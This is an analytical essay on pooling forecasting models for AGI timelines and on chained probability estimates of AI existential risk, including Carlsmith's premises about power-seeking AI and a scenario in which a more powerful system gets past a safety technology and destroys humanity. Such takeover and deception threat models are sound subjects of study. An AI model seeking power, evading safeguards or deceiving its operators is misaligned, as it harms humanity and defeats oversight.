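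The pooled date of 2089 is far from the median of each of the five models. Two of the medians fall between 2050 and 2065, and the other three fall after 2100. The reason for this gap is more useful than the pooled date. Epoch AI suggests that the outside-view models allow more for the possibility that AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs, while the inside-view models extrapolate the inputs that drive progress now. The choice between them therefore depends on whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, which is the kind of question Page hopes conflicting models will raise.

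### Two pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several probabilities into one. If three models give probabilities of 70%, 30% and 5% that AGI will arrive by a certain date, their arithmetic mean is 35%. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by first converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), which gives 7/3, 3/7 and 1/19. The cube root of their product is about 0.375, which converts back to a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

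The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one model is right and each has a one-in-three chance of being that model. For this reason, Epoch AI combined the five models with a weighted arithmetic mean, although none of them is likely to be exactly right. The arithmetic mean also limits the influence of a single extreme forecast. If the lowest probability were 0.01% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 33%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 4%.

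For the judgements, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already considered all the evidence they thought relevant. This rule gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose something happens that is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by the date as if it won't, so everyone should double their odds. The geometric mean rises to 43% either way, while the arithmetic mean gives 46% if they update first and 52% if they pool first.

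Epoch AI warned that its results depended even more on the pooling method than on the weights. For 2050, at least, the weights matter more. With the average weights, the five models' published probabilities for that year give 29% by the arithmetic mean and 24% by the geometric mean of odds, a much smaller gap than the one between the two reviewers. (Epoch AI's own figure of 27% comes from its fitted curves.)

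### What happened to biological anchors

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributes the error in Cotra's forecast mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her forecast implied that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, assumed somewhat slower progress than it found, and acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

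The choice of anchors mattered far less. Alexander notes that removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. In a rough calculation where AGI needs a trillion times the computing power of 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches that level in about 22 years and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12. By comparison, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 100 shifts the date by less than four years, even at the slower rate. Cotra averaged over the anchors, but every anchor used the same figure for algorithmic progress, so averaging could not correct that figure. Another analyst put updated figures into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model and got a date of 2030.

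*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher, arguing that averaging removes noise only if the process that generates the estimates is sound. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which the essay takes as a sign that the process was unsound. It compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of helpful aliens. The two extremes may cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. The point about averaging is right in general but weaker as a criticism of Cotra, because the mistake that most distorted the forecast was an ordinary error in a growth rate, and the model gives a plausible date once that error is corrected.

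If current estimates are right, the other forecasts in the review were also too late. Alexander writes that even Samotsvety's median of 2043 now feels late, and semi-informative priors gave a much later date. In that case, pooling biological anchors with the outside views would have made the forecast worse by moving the median from 2052 to 2089.

### Newer forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, compared several methods in December 2025 and then relied mostly on one. The group's model starts with data from the research organisation METR on the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It extrapolates the trend in task length to the point where AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It then allows for slower growth in computing power, AI that speeds up AI research, and the possibility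 that the trend accelerates.

The forecasters took other methods into account only through judgement. One method extrapolated the revenue of AI companies, which was about $20 billion and growing roughly fourfold a year, and would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031. Eli Lifland set his median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He writes that he doesn't trust the model very much but trusts no other single method more.

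This is closer to adjusting one model than to pooling several, and it makes the forecast sensitive to how that model works. The new version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. About three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data. Changes of this size are a good reason to consult other models.

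In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone else with a wide range of dates. A narrow range would mean treating it as very unlikely that some of these people see things more clearly than you do. He suggests that a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Ege Erdil's forecasts would be a reasonable choice. The mixture takes the arithmetic mean of their probabilities for each year. Its variance is the average variance of the three forecasts plus the variance of their means, so it widens as the experts disagree more.

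Ord recommends pooling but doesn't appear to have used it for his own forecast, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong, but it still matters for planning. Someone who takes it seriously would prepare for an early arrival and also start projects that take a decade to produce results.

### Weights and shared inputs

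Kokotajlo has criticised people who add up several inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition, and who believe that research on forecasting supports this. The research that gave outside views their good reputation was about reference classes, but people now use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even a dislike of strange conclusions. He argues, correctly, that the success of reference classes isn't evidence for every method with the same label. But he accepts that using several models is sometimes appropriate, and in December 2025 he gave some weight to both his intuition and the revenue trend. The best response to his criticism is probably to name each method and publish its weight, as Epoch AI did.

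Equal weighting requires no intuition, but it gives a model that hardly applies as much influence as one that fits the case. One of Epoch AI's five models predicts when scientists will be able to simulate a whole human brain, which has little to do with how AI is developing. The reviewers gave it an average weight of 0.03. Equal weighting would have raised this to 0.20 and lowered the pooled chance of advanced AI by 2050 from 29% to 20%.

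Models with different names can also share inputs. Cotra's personal forecast, one of the five judgements in Epoch AI's review, came from an updated version of her model. Holden Karnofsky's, another of the five, drew on several of the models in the review. Samotsvety selected its members partly for their results on Metaculus, whose community forecast was also in the review. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) used predictions from a tournament of 169 forecasters as inputs to Cotra's model. The resulting date therefore depends on the structure of that model as well as on the forecasters' predictions.

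Social pressure could have a similar effect. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have changed another input to keep the date respectable. Alexander doubts this because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. The commenter replied that Cotra did have room to adjust, since she later shortened her timeline through about five other changes. Neither can settle the matter, but such pressure would push many forecasters in the same direction.

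Most groups that recently forecast AI progress erred in the same direction, by underestimating it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

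Superforecasters, the public and experts shared this bias, so averaging their forecasts could not have removed it. Adding the company leaders' forecasts would have helped, but their error was so small that they would have needed most of the weight in the average, and few people in early 2025 would have given them that much.

The bias didn't affect every question. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was almost exactly right (40% against an actual 40.7%). But the survey's larger misses were all underestimates. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 too low on a test of simple computer tasks.

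Todd made the same mistake himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by September 2026 it had reached 94%. He attributes this partly to uncertainty about whether a speed-up in progress in 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. In effect he had averaged two models, and the faster one was right.

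## AI risk estimates that rest on a single argument

Forecasters of AI progress usually find out within a few years how wrong they were, as Todd did. People who estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for all of humanity can't check their answers this way, and many of their estimates rest on one argument. They break the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The result is useful only if the whole argument is right.

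### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made one of the most influential estimates of this kind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates how likely power-seeking AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

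| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
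| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so the premises don't have to be independent. But whoever estimates the probabilities has to imagine having already learned several alarming things, and Carlsmith worries that people do this badly.

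Small errors in the probabilities of the premises compound if they are all in the same direction. Six premises at 70% each multiply to 12%, and six at 90% multiply to 53%, so someone who is a little too doubtful about every premise could understate the risk more than fourfold. Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

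He also suspects that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If so, splitting an argument into more premises lowers the final estimate. He got about 5% again when he used only three premises, but he admits that this is a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. The product of the probabilities is also a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power even if one of the premises is false.

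### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give an argument for danger with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper counts a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction and looks thousands of years ahead. It then describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming powerful enough, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals could lead them to leave people alone, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

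Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets a risk of 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets 66%. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chances of survival, which differ only about threefold. Cappelen and colleagues argue that all four ways face serious obstacles, so they reject the optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is at least 5%.

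Critics of Carlsmith can attack one doubtful premise, but to dispute the estimate by Cappelen and colleagues they have to name what will save humanity and say how reliable it is. That estimate is still one chain of conditional probabilities, though, and is just as sensitive to the number of steps. Adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of working, would cut the estimated risk from 6.25% to about 3%.

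### When the argument might be wrong

A calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Their test case was the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than the calculated risk. The analysis did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety even though nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Two other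 researchers noticed this only after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate was still tiny.

Arguments about future AI are much less secure than arguments in physics, so correcting for possible flaws can change a risk estimate substantially in either direction. Suppose the risk if the argument fails, P(X|not A), is 10%. If an argument puts the risk at 0.1% but has a 20% chance of being flawed, the corrected estimate is about 2%. If an argument puts the risk at 95% but has a 30% chance of being flawed, the corrected estimate is about 70%. The table also gives results for other values of P(X|not A).

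| Argument's estimate | Chance it is flawed | Total if P(X\|not A) is 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 95% | 30% | 66.8% | 69.5% | 75.5% |

The low estimate depends almost entirely on the risk if the argument fails, which is the number people know least about. Not knowing that risk doesn't make it either low or high, though people may be tempted to set it near zero. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of a similar mistake, which is to argue that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will go.

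A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If two arguments for 0.1% each have a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%, and the total falls from 2.1% to about 0.5%. Physicists strengthened the Large Hadron Collider's safety case this way. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, which makes them easier to rule out, and that stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two arguments about AI often share an assumption, in which case the second helps much less.

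### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, describes two ways to make a decision. Sequence thinking puts everything into one model and accepts whatever follows from the best guess at each step. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones. In cluster thinking, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as important.

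Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one wrong number can ruin a sequence. His example is Robin Hanson's list of ten propositions that together support signing up to have your body frozen after death. Hanson gave each one a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should be 1 in 100,000, or if he missed a condition that unlikely, the argument for signing up fails.

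Yet Karnofsky also writes that the world needs more sequence thinking. It opens assumptions to criticism, produces ideas that conventional wisdom would reject, and can help people understand a subject well enough to predict what happens in unfamiliar conditions. He prefers to use sequence thinking when investigating a question and cluster thinking when making a decision. Cluster thinking is close to many-model thinking, but he doesn't mention Page and credits Tetlock, Muehlhauser and several others for related ideas.

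Cluster thinking often includes a presumption against strange conclusions, which is a disadvantage if the truth about AI is strange. Karnofsky admits he initially resisted other people's views on global catastrophic risks because the views seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He later decided that these views were extremely important and that he had underestimated the work behind them.

### The case for one explicit chain

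Adding models doesn't always improve an estimate. If astronomers track an asteroid and calculate that it will hit the Earth next year, nobody should average their result with the historical rate of impacts, because the orbit calculation uses much better evidence. Karnofsky accepts this, since cluster thinking gives nearly all the weight to a calculation that is robust enough. The disagreement is about whether any argument about AI is that robust. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% suggests that his argument isn't, and he says much the same.

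Outside views also require choosing a reference class, a problem Yudkowsky raised. Advanced AI resembles a new species that displaces an older one, but it also resembles the many technologies that people wrongly expected to transform the world. A causal argument at least uses facts about AI itself.

With an explicit chain, people can also see where they disagree. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 40% may agree about everything except how hard it is to build safe systems. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what prominent optimists and pessimists said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and finds that they differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts rather than their morals. Finding the disagreement doesn't end it, though. An earlier project brought opposing experts together for months, and their views hardly converged.

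### A merged model and Cowen's complaint

In a May 2023 podcast interview with Russ Roberts (Cowen 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*), Tyler Cowen complained that people worried about AI had never produced a formal model of the catastrophe. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that after about 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted this with COVID and climate change, where people can inspect the models and test them against data. His claim was literally false, because Carlsmith had published his calculation two years earlier, but Carlsmith's numbers were judgements that nobody had tested.

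*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) combines Carlsmith's argument with other evidence. It comes from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, whose team turned the argument into an interactive computer model. Users enter their own probabilities for the six premises or use those of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was about 9%. The model can also fit a curve to their answers on each premise to represent how much experts disagree.

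Users then rate several outside-view considerations, including how accurate past predictions of human extinction and transformative technology were, and whether AI is like a second intelligent species. Finally, they choose how much weight to give each part. They might count Carlsmith's argument three times as heavily as the outside views, for example. The model then combines everything into one probability.

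The MTAIR team explain that they can't just count the arguments on each side, because the arguments almost always share assumptions. Ten arguments that all assume AI systems will pursue long-term goals would all fail if that assumption were false. The team let users decide how much weight to give each argument, so users can't rely on the model to settle disagreements about the weights.

When they made each of Carlsmith's probabilities more uncertain, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed. Reading the lower median as lower risk is a common mistake, because the mean is what matters for a decision. Suppose two premises each deserve a probability of either 20% or 80%, with equal chances. Their product is then 4%, 16%, 16% or 64%. The median is 16%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if both premises had a probability of exactly 50%.

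This depends on the errors being independent. If someone is too optimistic or too pessimistic about both premises at once, the product is either 4% or 64%, and the mean rises to 34%. The MTAIR model treats the errors as independent, although its team says this is probably false. The model may understate the mean risk, because people who are pessimistic about one premise are often pessimistic about the others.

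Multiplying probabilities also makes an outcome look less likely the more things it requires. Carlsmith's model requires six things for a catastrophe, but other researchers, such as Nate Soares, think survival requires a long list of successes. If each of six requirements had a 70% chance, the risk of catastrophe would be 12% in a model like Carlsmith's and 88% in a model where survival required all six. The team wanted to compare both kinds of model but had built only Carlsmith's kind. Their merged model is therefore still one causal argument with adjustments, some way from the diverse ensemble Page recommends.

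It meets Cowen's demand for assumptions that people can inspect, but not his demand for a test against data. A commenter on the article replies that nobody has an equation for whether a government will decide to build nuclear weapons either, and that analysts use war games and expert judgement for such questions. This reply seems reasonable for the political steps but works less well for the technical ones, such as how hard it is to build safe systems, where experiments could provide some evidence.

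### Successors

Some newer work addresses narrower questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the size of the damage. Analysts start from historical data and estimate how much AI changes each number. The first application was to cyberattacks, which are common enough to provide a baseline, so the method is closer to what Cowen asked for. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes combining written scenarios with the kind of model insurers use, in which both the number of disasters and the loss from each are random.

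Human extinction has no such baseline. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components but found no expert estimates for any of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the field has no agreed method. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, usually without justification. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated. Bayesian networks, which represent how each variable depends on others, can include these correlations, but someone has to estimate them. The paper lists how to use several models together as an open question.

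### Pooling without outcomes

Suppose one model of ten puts the risk at 30% and the other nine put it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 3.1%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.2%, about 17 times lower. If the nine low models all rest on the same assumption, it might be fairer to count them as one model, which would raise the arithmetic mean to 15%.

He and his colleagues could learn how to weight their models from tens of thousands of recorded choices, but nobody can do that for estimates of AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, it will be too late to use the lesson. If it doesn't, we will learn very little, because humanity will probably survive whether the risk is 3.1% or 0.2%. Survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

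Short-term questions are a poor test of long-term forecasts. The 2022 tournament asked 169 forecasters both kinds of question, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI systems reached on three tests, while superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. This is some reason to trust the experts more on AI, but predicting test scores is very different from predicting whether people will keep control of AI.

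The opinions range from 0% to almost 100%, and collecting more of them doesn't necessarily help. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Kauk warns that their answers aren't independent and probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but made them less certain.

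### Choosing safeguards without an agreed probability

Page uses models for more than prediction, and some of these uses, such as communication, don't require an agreed probability. The MTAIR team describe a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California, in which an explicit model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. AI risk is harder because the parties disagree even about what could happen, but they could still use a shared model to find out which assumptions divide them.

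Models can also help people design safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each way humanity could survive AI calls for different work, and that work on one can conflict with work on another. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without a disaster to alarm people, research continues, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. Someone who expects a ban to save humanity may therefore see less value in preventing accidents than someone who relies on oversight. Averaging their risk estimates would hide this conflict.

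Other safeguards, such as better methods for detecting AI systems that deceive their operators, look useful under several models. Better detection would help people disable dangerous systems and give researchers real failures to study, and it could provide evidence for a ban before a disaster happens. In Carlsmith's argument, early warnings lower the risk if people respond to them, so detection would help there. It would probably be worth paying for whether the risk is 0.2% or 3.1%, although the right amount to spend would depend on which figure is closer to the truth.
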